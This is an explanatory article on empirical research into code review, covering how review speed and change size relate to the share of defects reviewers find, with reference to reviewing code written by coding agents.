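# Change size, review speed and defect detection in the review of AI-generated code

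## How code review works and how its success is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads program code, usually before it joins the version that the rest of the team builds on. Reviewers look for defects and for working code that the next programmer will struggle to understand. They read a *change*, a set of edits submitted together for review. GitHub, a widely used host for shared code, calls a change a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. The author of a change may be a person or a *coding agent*, an AI system that plans, writes and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. Studies since the 1970s report that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects when they read faster and when they receive more code at once. How much readers can rely on those reports depends on what review involved at the time and what the researchers counted.

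### From submission to merge

Most teams now follow roughly the same sequence in code review. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 327 studies, divides it into six steps: creating the change, assigning reviewers, commenting, revising, approving and merging. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works at Google, using interviews, a survey and the logs of about 9 million changes from January 2014 to July 2016.

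A Google developer edits some files and opens the change in Critique, the company's internal review tool. Critique shows the differences between the old and new code, along with warnings from automatic analysers. When the developer is satisfied, they send the change to one or more reviewers. Critique can suggest people who have recently edited or reviewed the same files.

The reviewer opens the same display in a browser. She sees the analysers' warnings beside the code, in a different colour from human comments, along with the results of automated tests and style checks. She attaches comments to particular lines, and the author must deal with all but the optional ones. The author replies or uploads a new version, and the reviewer can then look at only the differences between the two versions. Over 80% of changes needed at most one such round. Once nothing is outstanding, the reviewer marks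 the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and the author can merge it into the shared code.

The reviewer therefore decides whether the code may go in as it stands, and she can do so without writing anything. Most of the Google changes had no comments beyond the approval. Such a *silent approval* may follow an hour of careful study or a glance, and the comment thread looks the same in both cases.

*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) found that several open-source projects let trusted developers merge their work first and expect core developers to review it afterwards, although review before merging was more common.

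### Inspection and modern code review

The older measurements come from *inspection*, a formal and much more laborious kind of review that Fagan introduced at IBM and described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). He recommended a team of four: a trained moderator, preferably from another project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each studied the material alone. They then met while one member, usually the coder, paraphrased it aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The team recorded errors and graded them as major or minor, but Fagan told them not to look for solutions. Afterwards the author fixed every recorded error and the moderator checked the fixes. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

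Fagan's inspections took a lot of time. For systems programming, he planned on 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. He limited sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. At those rates, a thousand lines took each participant 8 hours of preparation and nearly 7 hours of meetings, or about 59 person-hours for a team of four, before any repairs. He estimated that the whole process, including repairs, took 90 to 100 person-hours.

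In *modern code review*, the lightweight form in the Google example, people review each change in a software tool, usually without a meeting. There is no separate preparation stage, so the review consists entirely of the reading the reviewer does on opening the change. The median Google change had 24 lines, compared with the 263 that Sadowski and colleagues quote for Lucent, which used traditional inspections. Fewer than a quarter of the Google changes had more than one reviewer. The median time for the entire review was under four hours, including the time a change waited for someone to open it. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, with a median of 2.6. The researchers estimated this from the tool logs by grouping a person's actions on one change into a single session if no gap exceeded ten minutes.

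How much modern review loses by dropping the meeting depends on whether inspectors found most errors there or while preparing for it. Fagan expected them to find most in the meeting. In *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, a later guide for practitioners, Wiegers estimates that they find perhaps 75% in individual preparation, a rule of thumb for which he gives no data. If he is roughly right, modern review has kept the productive part of inspection, a person reading alone, and loses more by having fewer readers who each spend less time. Either way, results from four prepared inspectors may not apply to a single reviewer reading code in a browser.

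### The measures

Suppose a 400-line change contains 10 defects, and a reviewer reads it in two hours and finds 5 of them. Five measures describe this review.

- *Change size* is the number of lines, and sometimes files, that a change adds, removes or alters. Here it is 400 lines of code (LOC).
- *Review speed* is the number of lines read per hour of review, here 200. Older papers call it the review rate or inspection rate.
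- *Yield* is the number of defects found divided by the number present when review began, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. Fagan called it "error detection efficiency".
- *Found-defect density* is the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed (kLOC), here 12.5.
- *Defects found per hour* is 2.5.

A review rate in lines per hour depends on how both lines and hours are counted. Fagan counted executable instructions and declarations but not comments, so a tool that counts every line added or removed will report a larger number for the same work. His rate of 150 lines an hour was for a meeting of four people, which is fewer than 40 lines per person-hour.

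Found-defect density is yield multiplied by true defect density. In the example, the yield is one half and the true density is 25 defects per kLOC, so the found-defect density is 12.5 per kLOC. The table below compares the original review with two invented variations. All three reviews cover a 400-line change.

| Review | Speed (LOC/hour) | Yield | Found-defect density (per kLOC) | Defects found per hour |
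|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 defects present, 2 hours, 5 found | 200 | 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 defects present, 30 minutes, 3 found | 800 | 30% | 7.5 | 6 |
| 20 defects present, 2 hours, 5 found | 200 | 25% | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The hurried reviewer in the middle row finds the most defects per hour, because the easiest ones turn up early, but she misses 7 of the 10. In the bottom row, the code had twice as many defects and 15 escaped, but every measure except yield matches the top row. Yield is the measure that matters because it alone determines what fraction of the defects reaches the next stage, whether that is testing or users.

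Defects per hour is useful for comparing review with other ways of spending the same time. IfSQ's *Inspection is nearly twice as fast* summarises a 1987 paper by Card, McGarry and Page on NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, where code inspection found about 3.3 defects per hour of effort and testing found 1.8. That is a reason to inspect code, but it doesn't show how many defects the inspectors missed.

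### Why field studies rarely know the yield

Calculating yield requires knowing how many defects the code contained before review, which nobody knows in ordinary work. An experimenter can plant defects in a program and so know the total. A company can estimate the total by adding the defects found in review to those that testing and users find later. Fagan did this for a COBOL program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspection found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit testing found 8 more, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. Dividing 38 by 46 gives a yield of 82%.

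That figure combines the design and code inspections of a program written by two programmers. The total excludes any error that nobody ran into within six months, so the true yield was the same or lower. In a systems-programming case, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. The Aetna team worked much faster than the systems programmers, at 709 statements an hour in preparation for the code inspection and 539 in the meeting. The faster team thus had the higher yield, though on a different kind of program, so even in this first paper speed cannot have been the only influence on yield.

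*A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) applies the same idea on a larger scale, combining data from several hundred inspections with later test results to relate effort per thousand lines to effectiveness. Studies can also compare the defects each method misses without estimating the total. In equivalent testing, Fagan found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in inspected code than in code reviewed by walk-through, a looser group reading led by the code's author. He also reported a 23% gain in coding productivity, because programmers spent less time on repairs.

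Most studies of modern review have no such totals and use substitutes, such as the density of defects found. Fagan used this measure to rank modules. In his example, inspections found 31 errors per thousand lines in a module named Echo and 15 in one named Delta. He noted that the ranking holds only if the inspections found a fairly constant share of the errors present. Otherwise, Echo may simply have had better inspectors. This is a serious difficulty for research on review speed, because when quickly reviewed changes show few defects, the reviewers may have missed more, or the code may have been simple and therefore both quick to read and low in defects.

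Researchers also use review comments as a substitute for defect counts. Open-source developers do not record the defects they find in review, so Rigby and colleagues counted the "issues" that reviewers raised, which included false alarms and questions. Some researchers count reverts, which are later changes that undo a merged one, but this leaves out problems that nobody noticed or that developers fixed in another way.

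Code review can also be judged by the bugs that users report after a release. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated an earlier analysis of Qt, a large C++ project, and extended it to Google's Chrome browser. They tried to predict the number of later bugs in each component from measures such as the length of the review discussion and the number of rushed reviews. Models without any review measures fitted the data as well or better, while a component's size, earlier defects and authorship were more consistent predictors. This is weak evidence that review does nothing, because the number of bugs in a component is only indirectly related to how any single change was read. The measure of speed was also crude, since a review counted as rushed if it went faster than 200 lines an hour, timed from upload to approval.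 A reviewer could leave a 400-line change overnight and approve it in five minutes the next morning, and the review would not count as rushed.

### Defects that users never see

Yield also depends on what counts as a defect. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) identified three definitions in the literature. The narrowest includes only code that makes the system fail, a wider one includes any incorrect code, and the widest includes any departure from quality. They used the widest to classify 388 findings from nine reviews at a Finnish software company and 371 findings from 23 reviews by university students.

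About three quarters of the findings did not affect the visible functioning of the software. They were classed as evolvability defects, such as misleading names, missing explanations, or functions in the wrong place. Excluding false alarms, the share of these defects was 77% in the company and 85% among the students. The company's developers had run quick tests before review, which probably removed some functional defects and raised the share, but counting doubtful cases as functional lowered it. One company is limited evidence, but an earlier study of 130 inspection sessions, cited in the paper, also found that most defects concerned evolvability.

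These findings have practical value. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment that compared two systems with the same functions. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the system with the poorer structure and 36% longer to fix its errors. Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 engineers about a recent change, only two said that the review comments had found a bug.

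The mixture complicates measurement, though. If the 5 defects in the worked example were all functional, a reviewer with the Finnish company's habits would have recorded about 22 findings in total, and the found-defect density would have been 55 per kLOC instead of 12.5. Two studies of identical reviews can differ by that much just because one counts problems with names and comments. Yields are comparable only when the same definition of a defect applies to both the defects found and the defects present.

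Yang and colleagues already see a widening gap between the complexity of software and the capacity of its reviewers, which has stayed roughly the same. Coding agents can multiply the number of changes waiting for review without adding reviewers. The question is whether yield, the share of defects that reviewers find, falls when agents write the code and, if it does, whether splitting the same code into smaller changes restores it.

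## Review speed and the share of defects found

Inspection guides usually advise reviewers to read no more than about 200 lines of code an hour. Checking whether slower reading finds a larger share of defects requires a record of the defects that reviewers missed. A training course for software engineers produces such a record.

### Yield in the Personal Software Process

In the Personal Software Process (PSP), engineers typically write ten programs, following a more structured procedure as the course goes on. They record the time spent in each phase and log every defect, noting the phases in which they introduced and removed it. From the seventh program on, they review their own design and later their own code, before compiling it.

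This log provides an estimate of the total number of defects, which most field studies lack. Suppose an engineer removes four defects in code review, three more during compilation, and one in testing. The program had at least eight defects when the review began, so the yield was 50%. Like Fagan's figure for the Aetna program, this is an upper limit, because the log omits any defect that testing also missed.

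Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two PSP data sets of 371 and 246 programs. Review speed had a significant effect on the share of defects found, even after they accounted for the developer's ability and other features of the work. Developers who reviewed at 200 LOC an hour or less found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two thirds in design reviews.

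Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, his doctoral thesis, had already analysed similar data in more detail, with 616 code reviews of programs in C and 330 in C++. He fitted this equation to each set:

yield = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × program size + b₃ × coding time + b₄ × review time

Coding time and review time are measured in hours per thousand lines, so a higher review time means slower reading. Paulk measured ability by the average quality of each student's first three programs, written before the course introduced reviews. The coefficient b₄ estimates how much yield changes with reading speed among students of similar ability who wrote programs of similar size and spent similar time coding them.

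Students found 2 to 4 percentage points more of their defects for each extra hour of review per thousand lines, depending on the language and on whether Paulk excluded outliers. Slowing from 400 to 200 lines an hour adds 2.5 hours per thousand lines, so the equation predicts a gain of 5 to 10 points. Ability and program size made no significant difference to the share found in code review, but students who had spent longer coding found a smaller share.

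The equation is unreliable at very high review speeds, though. For a C program that took 20 hours of coding per thousand lines, it predicts a yield of roughly 20% from a review that took no time. The true yield must fall to zero at some point, but the fitted line doesn't show where.

A student who finishes the course can contribute four reviewed programs, and these are not independent observations. Kemerer and Paulk therefore also used mixed models, which can give each student a separate baseline. Without separate baselines, a few unusually careful students could make the evidence look stronger than it is.

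Paulk also compared reviews slower than 200 LOC an hour with faster ones. In code reviews, the slower group found about 10 percentage points more of the defects in both C and C++. In design reviews, the slower group found 67% of the defects in C, against 48% for the faster group. In C++ the figures were 57% and 50%, a difference that could have been chance. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports broadly similar results from a later set of PSP data, in which design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design.

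Speed explained little of the difference between one review and another. All four variables together accounted for 8% to 10% of the variation in code-review yield. Within each speed group, the standard deviation of yield was close to 30 points, about three times the difference between the groups. Many reviews had a yield of exactly 0% or 100%, as one would expect if many programs had only a few defects left to find. Paulk found no speed at which yield clearly jumped. Most students read faster than 200 LOC an hour, and his data show no boundary between good and bad review at that speed.

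Two features of the course limit how far its results apply to modern code review. The students reviewed their own code, so they already knew what it was meant to do, but they may also have repeated the misunderstandings that caused the defects. They also reviewed before compiling, so some of the defects they found were typing and syntax errors that the compiler would have caught. A reviewer on GitHub normally sees code that already compiles, so the easiest defects are gone. A yield above 50% in a PSP review is therefore not a reliable estimate of the yield a GitHub reviewer would reach, even if slower reading helps her too.

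### Personal review and peer inspection in industry

Some companies keep similar logs in ordinary projects, using the Team Software Process, which extends the PSP to teams. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) uses data from 35 such projects in three organisations. In five avionics projects, developers reviewed their own code at over 700 LOC an hour and found 14% of the defects present. Their colleagues then inspected the code at a little over 200 LOC an hour and found 68% of the defects still present.

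The difference between the two figures cannot be attributed to slower review alone, because personal review and peer inspection also differ in other ways. In personal review, the author checks the code, often alone and soon after writing it. Peer inspection is done by colleagues who are new to the code, after earlier steps have already removed some defects.

The 14% yield for personal review came from a static analysis tool, a program that searches code for likely errors without running it. The avionics developers ran the tool around the time of personal review, and Nichols counted its findings under personal review. He gives the yield without the tool as zero. It is unlikely that developers who read their own code found nothing, so some of them may have corrected errors without logging them.

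The speeds are also uncertain. Nichols calculated them from logged effort, which may include the time of everyone who took part. If it does, 214 LOC an hour is a rate per person-hour, and each person in a three-person inspection would have been reading at about 640 LOC an hour, not much slower than authors reviewing their own code.

The results from Nichols's second organisation, which made business intelligence software, only partly support the idea that slower reading helps. Its developers reviewed their own code at about half the speed of the avionics developers and had a higher yield, 25% (24% without the tools). But its peer inspections had almost the same yield as the avionics inspections, despite going at less than a third of the speed.

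The table puts these figures beside Paulk's, including a set of formal inspections from a project that maintained a high-reliability system.

| Data | Activity | Speed (LOC/hour) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulk, PSP programs in C | Review of own code | Over 200 | 42% |
| Paulk, PSP programs in C | Review of own code | Under 200 | 52% |
| Paulk, PSP programs in C++ | Review of own code | Over 200 | 44% |
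| Paulk, PSP programs in C++ | Review of own code | Under 200 | 53% |
| Paulk, high-reliability project | Team inspection | Over 250 | 72% |
| Paulk, high-reliability project | Team inspection | Under 250 | 61% |
| Nichols, avionics | Review of own code, with tool | 709 | 14% |
| Nichols, avionics | Peer inspection | 214 | 68% |
| Nichols, business intelligence | Review of own code, with tools | 332 | 25% |
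| Nichols, business intelligence | Peer inspection | 64 | 65% |

In the high-reliability project, the faster inspections had the higher yield. Results varied so much across the 162 inspections that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10), but there is no sign that speed did harm. Most teams had between four and eight inspectors, so one person's lapse may have mattered less. Paulk suggests that the project's many quality controls made up for any weakness in one of them. That would explain why users rarely reported problems, but not the yield, since a defect that a later check caught counts as one the inspectors missed.

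### Pages per hour and preparation time

Two larger sets of inspections have no record of missed defects, so researchers could only compare how many defects inspectors found. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) covers 2,529 inspections of requirements, designs, test plans and code from 81 NASA projects. NASA recommends a range for the number of pages inspected per hour of meeting, which it derived from its own data in the early 1990s. Shull and Seaman checked whether inspectors found more defects when they stayed within that range.

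Up to 1994, the 115 inspections within the range found an average of 15.6 defects, compared with 7.4 in the 355 outside it. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, and the difference was not significant, although only 23 of these later inspections were within the range. A year earlier, the researchers had reported a benefit for the later projects too. They then discovered that some NASA centres had entered the combined hours of all participants as the length of the meeting. Correcting this changed the pages per hour, and the benefit disappeared.

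Across all years, inspections within the range took more effort, found more defects per page and found fewer defects per hour of effort. The result for defects per page has a built-in bias, however, because speed and defects per page both depend on the page count. Suppose that a team spends two hours on a 20-page document and finds 10 defects, which is 10 pages an hour and 0.5 defects per page. If the document also has a 50-page appendix that nobody reads, the record shows 35 pages an hour and 0.14 defects per page. The inspection then looks faster and less effective, although the team read the same pages at the same speed. Any comparison of speed with defects found per page or per line has this weakness, including the one in the Cisco study behind the threshold of 450 lines an hour that Conley quotes on his blog.

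*Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) treats size and effort as separate variables. It uses data from 340 reviews, 101 of them code reviews, at a Lucent development centre in Nuremberg. In its model, a larger document leads reviewers to spend more time preparing, more preparation leads them to find more defects, and size may also affect the number of defects directly.

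The researchers expected diminishing returns, so they assumed relationships of the form *defects = α × effort^β*, with β between 0 and 1. If β were 0.5, for example, doubling the preparation would raise the number of defects found by about 41%. They estimated the strength of each link in standard deviations so that they could compare links between quantities measured in different units.

In code reviews, an increase of one standard deviation in preparation effort was associated with an increase of 0.56 standard deviations in defects found, for code of the same size. The direct association between size and defects found was only 0.13 and not significant. The total effect of size was 0.29, more than half of which came through the extra preparation that larger components received. Preparation was also more strongly associated with defects found than size was in specification and design reviews.

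For code of a given size, total preparation rises when each reviewer reads more slowly, but also when more people take part, so its link with defects found may not reflect reading speed alone. Laitenberger and colleagues repeated the calculation with preparation per reviewer and found a similar link (0.52 for code), but still could not tell whether to add reviewers or give each one more time.

The Lucent reviewers were probably reading much faster than the guides recommend. The median component had 1,450 lines, excluding comments. Reviews usually involved 2 to 8 hours of preparation in total, and most commonly had three reviewers. If three people shared that preparation equally, each read a median component at 540 to 2,200 lines an hour. The link between preparation and defects therefore comes from speeds above most PSP guidelines, and much closer to how fast a busy reviewer might read a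 long change.

### Whether fast reading causes the misses

These results are usually explained by fast readers overlooking defects, but people may also read quickly because the code is simple and contains few defects. Or skilled and conscientious people may both take longer and find more, in which case telling a careless colleague to slow down would help less than expected from these results.

All of these remain possible under the NASA and Lucent results, which are counts of the defects found, not the share. Reviewers may even prepare more for a troublesome document because they expect problems. Laitenberger and colleagues held size constant, so they can rule out the simpler explanation that large components take longer to read and contain more defects. However, they assumed that the effect runs from preparation to defects, and they acknowledge that other models might fit the data equally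 well.

Simple code is much less of a problem in the PSP data, because the outcome is the share of defects found. A program with one defect has a yield of 100% if its author finds it in review, and Paulk excluded reviews of programs that had no defects. Simple code could explain the low yield of fast reviews only if its few defects were unusually hard to spot, which seems unlikely.

A different problem with these data is that finding defects slows a review down. PSP students log all the time they spend in the review phase, including time spent fixing the defects they find. Developers in Nichols's avionics and business intelligence projects took an average of 0.09 hours, or about five minutes, to fix a defect in personal review. Two students who each read a 100-line program containing five defects at 250 lines an hour would both spend 24 minutes reading.

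- The first finds four defects and spends 20 minutes fixing them. Her log shows 44 minutes, or 136 lines an hour, and a yield of 80%.
- The second finds one defect and fixes it in five minutes. His log shows 29 minutes, or 207 lines an hour, and a yield of 20%.

They read at the same speed, yet a researcher who divided lines by logged time would put them on opposite sides of the 200-line limit. None of the controls in Paulk's equation removes this effect, so it may account for some of the 10-point difference between his fast and slow groups.

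Skill is harder to rule out. Paulk and Kemerer allowed for ability, and speed still mattered. But Paulk measured ability by how clean a student's early programs were, and someone who writes clean code is not necessarily good at finding defects. Mixed models help only in part, because in their standard form they assume that a student's baseline is unrelated to reading speed. If careful students read slowly and also find more defects, some of the effect of their carefulness will still appear as an effect of speed. Comparing each student's slow reviews with the same student's fast ones would be a stronger test, but it would not control for things that vary from day to day, such as tiredness or a deadline.

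An experiment can remove these differences by assigning the conditions at random. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, did this at Lucent, in a live project to build a compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months they ran 88 inspections. For each one, they randomly chose the number of reviewers (one, two or four), whether one or two teams would inspect the code, and whether the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began. They also drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

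The researchers randomly assigned code and review arrangements to reviewers, so neither easy code nor skilled reviewers could systematically favour one condition. They counted only defects that would make the program fail, violate its design or waste resources, which were 18% of the issues that reviewers raised. They still had no complete record of the missed defects, so they compared the density of defects found. That comparison is fair here because random assignment should spread the defective code evenly across conditions.

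The number of reviewers and teams made no significant difference to how well the inspections found defects, although more reviewers meant more person-hours per thousand lines. Adding reading time by adding people therefore produced no clear gain, but there is no reason to assume that giving one person longer has the same effect. The exception was single inspections by one reviewer, which the researchers considered ineffective and stopped using after seven. This exception is important for modern code review, which often relies on one reader.

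Porter and colleagues' experiment shows how to separate the effect of an inspection's structure from the effects of the people and the code. It doesn't test whether reading faster makes reviewers miss more defects, because it didn't assign reading speeds. The organisation they studied generally kept preparation to 300 lines over at most two hours, and the experiment set no time limit of its own.

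The study suggests why field data on speed are hard to interpret. The researchers tried to estimate the number of missed defects from the overlap between reviewers' lists but gave up, partly because reviewers of the same code often found completely different defects. In a 1998 paper on the sources of variation in inspections, which Laitenberger and colleagues summarise, Porter and three co-authors found that the reviewers, the code's author and the code unit all had significant effects on the results. They also called for research on how much preparation time and the number of defects found affect each other. Unless a researcher assigns different reading times for the same code, any of these influences can be mistaken for an effect of speed.

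Fast review probably causes some missed defects. A reviewer with almost no time cannot find much, and the association between speed and misses persists in the PSP data after controlling for ability. But the best available estimate for code review is that slow readers find about 10 percentage points more of the defects than fast readers, and that may be too high. The 54-point difference between personal review and peer inspection in the avionics projects does not measure how much a reviewer would gain by slowing down.

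## Change size and the share of defects found

The effects of change size and review speed are hard to separate. A reviewer with a free hour can read a 200-line change at 200 lines an hour, but she has to read a 1,000-line change at 1,000 lines an hour. If she finds a smaller share of the defects in the larger change, the cause may be her speed, or large changes may be harder to review at any speed. Splitting the 1,000 lines into five changes could help if size is the problem, but it won't let her read more slowly if she still has only an hour for all five.

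### The Cisco study and its thresholds

The best-known limit on change size, 200 to 400 lines, comes from a study that the software company Smart Bear finished at Cisco Systems in May 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* is Smart Bear's own summary of the study. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software before the change entered the shared code. Smart Bear collected data on 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The reviewers worked in a browser and held no meetings, so their process was much closer to modern code review than Fagan's inspections were.

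The developers used Code Collaborator, a review tool sold by Smart Bear. Jason Cohen, the company's founder, wrote the book that reports the study. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, he said that the lightweight process saved four hours per review compared with formal inspection, and that other features of the tool saved another 2.5. But nobody at Cisco did formal inspections alongside the study, so it had no control group for that comparison.

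The tool recorded the number of lines, the time spent and the defects found. Smart Bear did not fully trust the defect records, so its analysts picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random, read the discussions and counted the defects themselves, as Mike Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (2009). They defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. Like the widest definition in Mäntylä and Lassenius, this includes clearer names and better comments.

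Smart Bear drew these recommendations from the data:

- Review fewer than 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400.
- Read at less than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code.
- Stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at most.
- Expect to find about 15 defects an hour.

Smart Bear derived the 60-minute limit from the other two. It argued that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. This doesn't follow, because a reviewer who keeps to both limits needs at least an hour for 400 lines and could take two. The company also says that its own data and other studies show reviewers tiring after 60 to 90 minutes, which is plausible, and Fagan had already limited his sessions to two hours. But tiredness is a reason to limit how much a reviewer reads in one sitting,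 and she could still review a 1,000-line change over several days.

It is also unclear what Smart Bear counted as a line. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that he includes comments and blank lines. In *Code review study*, a message to the developers of the open-source project OpenStack, Buffington (2013) complained that the Cisco report does not define the term. The totals of 3.2 million lines and 2,500 reviews give an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few very large changes could explain this, or the count may include unchanged lines.

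According to a message Mark (2013) sent to the same mailing list, Smart Bear excluded reviews of changes longer than 10,000 lines from its analysis. He thought this didn't account enough for differences in difficulty. Replacing one function name with another throughout a project produces a huge change that is safer than a tricky one-line bug fix. Mark preferred the rule that each change should make one logical alteration, however many lines that takes.

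### Why defects per line fall as changes grow

The size limit is based on a chart that plots the density of defects found against the number of lines under review. Density falls sharply above 200 lines, and Smart Bear concluded that reviewers become less effective when they receive more code. But Conley also quotes a statement from the study that reviewers found defects at a constant hourly rate regardless of the size of the review, which is enough to make density fall as size increases.

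The table assumes that a reviewer finds 15 defects per hour of reading and that all the code contains 100 defects per thousand lines. It shows her yield if she spends one hour on each change, and if she spends five hours on the largest one.

| Change size (LOC) | Time | Speed (LOC/hour) | Defects found | Found-defect density (per kLOC) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 hour | 200 | 15 | 75 | 75% |
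| 400 | 1 hour | 400 | 15 | 37.5 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 200 | 75 | 75 | 75% |

Found-defect density drops from 75 to 15 per kLOC across the first three rows, although the reviewer reads with the same skill throughout. The yield drops as well, so she misses a larger share of the defects, because each line of the 1,000-line change gets a fifth as much time as each line of the 200-line change. If she had five hours and didn't tire, she would find the same share in 1,000 lines as in 200. If she instead received the 1,000 lines as five separate changes and spent 12 minutes on each, she would find three defects in each, or 15 in total, the same number as in the single change.

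The number of defects found per 1,000 lines equals 1,000 times the defects found per hour, divided by the lines read per hour. If reviewers find defects at a constant hourly rate, this density depends only on how fast they read.

The same arithmetic may explain the study's speed threshold of 450 lines an hour, above which 87% of reviews had below-average defect density. Conley quotes an average density of 32 defects per kLOC. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour matches that average at about 470 lines an hour and falls below it if she reads faster.

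The 87% is also less striking than it looks. In the sample of 300, 61% of the reviews found no defects, and the rest were spread evenly between 10 and 130 defects per kLOC. So about two thirds of all the reviews, fast and slow together, must have found fewer defects per kLOC than average.

The hourly rate may not have been constant. Conley quotes the finding that 94% of reviews, whatever their size, found fewer than 20 defects an hour, but the rate could stay below 20 and still fall as changes get larger. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020), a blog post, gives a different account of the Cisco data, in which the rate starts to fall above 300 lines and drops markedly above 500. If that account is right, the size of a large change itself makes review somewhat less effective.

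Conley adds that the study found no clear relationship between the size of a change and the speed of its review. Defect density is the number of defects found per hour divided by the review speed, so if neither varied with size, density would hardly vary either. The three findings can therefore be only roughly true.

Very small changes distort the chart in another way. One defect in a 10-line change gives a density of 100 per kLOC, three times the Cisco average, while one defect in a 1,000-line change gives a density of 1. A 10-line change can only have a density of zero or at least 100, and the high values stand out. Adding up the defects and lines of all the changes under 200 lines would give a fairer figure, because it would include the many small changes in which reviewers found nothing.

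The chart also does not show how many defects the code contained. Large changes often include renamed or moved code, which may have fewer defects per line.

Smart Bear took low defect density as a sign of poor reviewing when changes were large, but as a sign of good code when authors had written explanatory notes for the reviewers. About 15% of the reviews had such notes, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. Authors might have corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and raising other matters, and decided that the code was cleaner. Conley found it more convincing that the notes had discouraged independent thinking.

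Cisco's reviewers could spend as long as they liked, yet they found fewer defects per line in large changes. Any team that doesn't set aside more time for larger changes should expect the same. But the curve can't show that reviewers do worse on a large change when they read it as slowly as a small one, and it doesn't justify a limit of 200 or 400 lines in particular.

SmartBear's later marketing makes claims that the study's data don't support. *Best Practices for Code Review* says that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70% to 90% of the defects. The study cannot support that figure because it did not count missed defects. In the Personal Software Process data, even developers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or less found only a little over half of the defects in their code. Another SmartBear page advertises a white paper in which defect density is "almost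 zero after 400" lines. But at the study's rate of 15 defects an hour, an hour-long review of 1,000 lines would find 15 defects per kLOC, nearly half the average density.

Another widely repeated figure, that 66% to 75% of all defects are detected in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines, seems to support the same limit. A textbook chapter on Tobias Dürschmid's website attributes it to a study by Mariotto and colleagues (2025) of 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source repositories. The abstract of *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* gives the same numbers of pull requests and repositories, but it describes automated scoring of pull-request quality rather than a count of defects.

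Even if the figure were correct, it would not support the limit, because the share of detected defects in a size range depends mainly on how much code people submit in that range. If 70% of all code arrived in changes of 200 to 400 lines, reviewers who were equally good at finding defects in changes of every size would find about 70% of their defects in those changes.

### Inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

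The Cisco pattern also appears in older data from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which did not sell review tools. Kelly, Sherif and Hops analysed 203 inspections from five projects in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (presented in 1990). Trained moderators led the meetings, and the researchers discarded 11 reports of inspections in which basic rules had been broken. An average inspection had about five participants, covered 35 pages and found 17 defects, four of them major.

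Inspectors found fewer defects per page when they had more pages to inspect, and the decline was steeper for minor defects. Kelly and colleagues concluded that adding pages reduces the number of defects found, but their chart shows defects per page, which can fall while the total rises. For example, a team that finds 10 defects in 10 pages and 20 defects in 40 pages has found twice as many defects at half the rate per page.

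JPL limited its inspection meetings to two hours, so a team with twice as many pages usually had to go through them about twice as fast. The researchers label the chart as showing the page rate, although its horizontal axis gives the number of pages per inspection. These data therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of speed.

Only 34 of the inspections were of code. The rest covered requirements, designs and test plans. Kelly and colleagues fitted a curve in which defects per page fall by almost half at each stage, from about 1.7 in requirements, through two levels of design, to about 0.3 in code. If teams tended to cover more pages per inspection when reviewing code than when reviewing requirements, that difference between document types alone would make defects per page fall as the page count rose.

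The two studies' defect counts are hardly comparable. JPL's inspectors needed an average of 1.1 staff hours to find a defect, while the rate at Cisco was 15 defects an hour, or one every four minutes. JPL's inspections involved a meeting of several people and ignored trivial mistakes in grammar and spelling, but the main reason for the difference may be that Smart Bear counted every edit that a review prompted as a defect.

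### Experiments with planted defects

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) asked 50 people, mostly professional developers, to review one small code change and two larger ones. They used planted defects so that they could measure directly what share the reviewers found. The reviewers found a larger share of the defects in the small change than in the larger ones.

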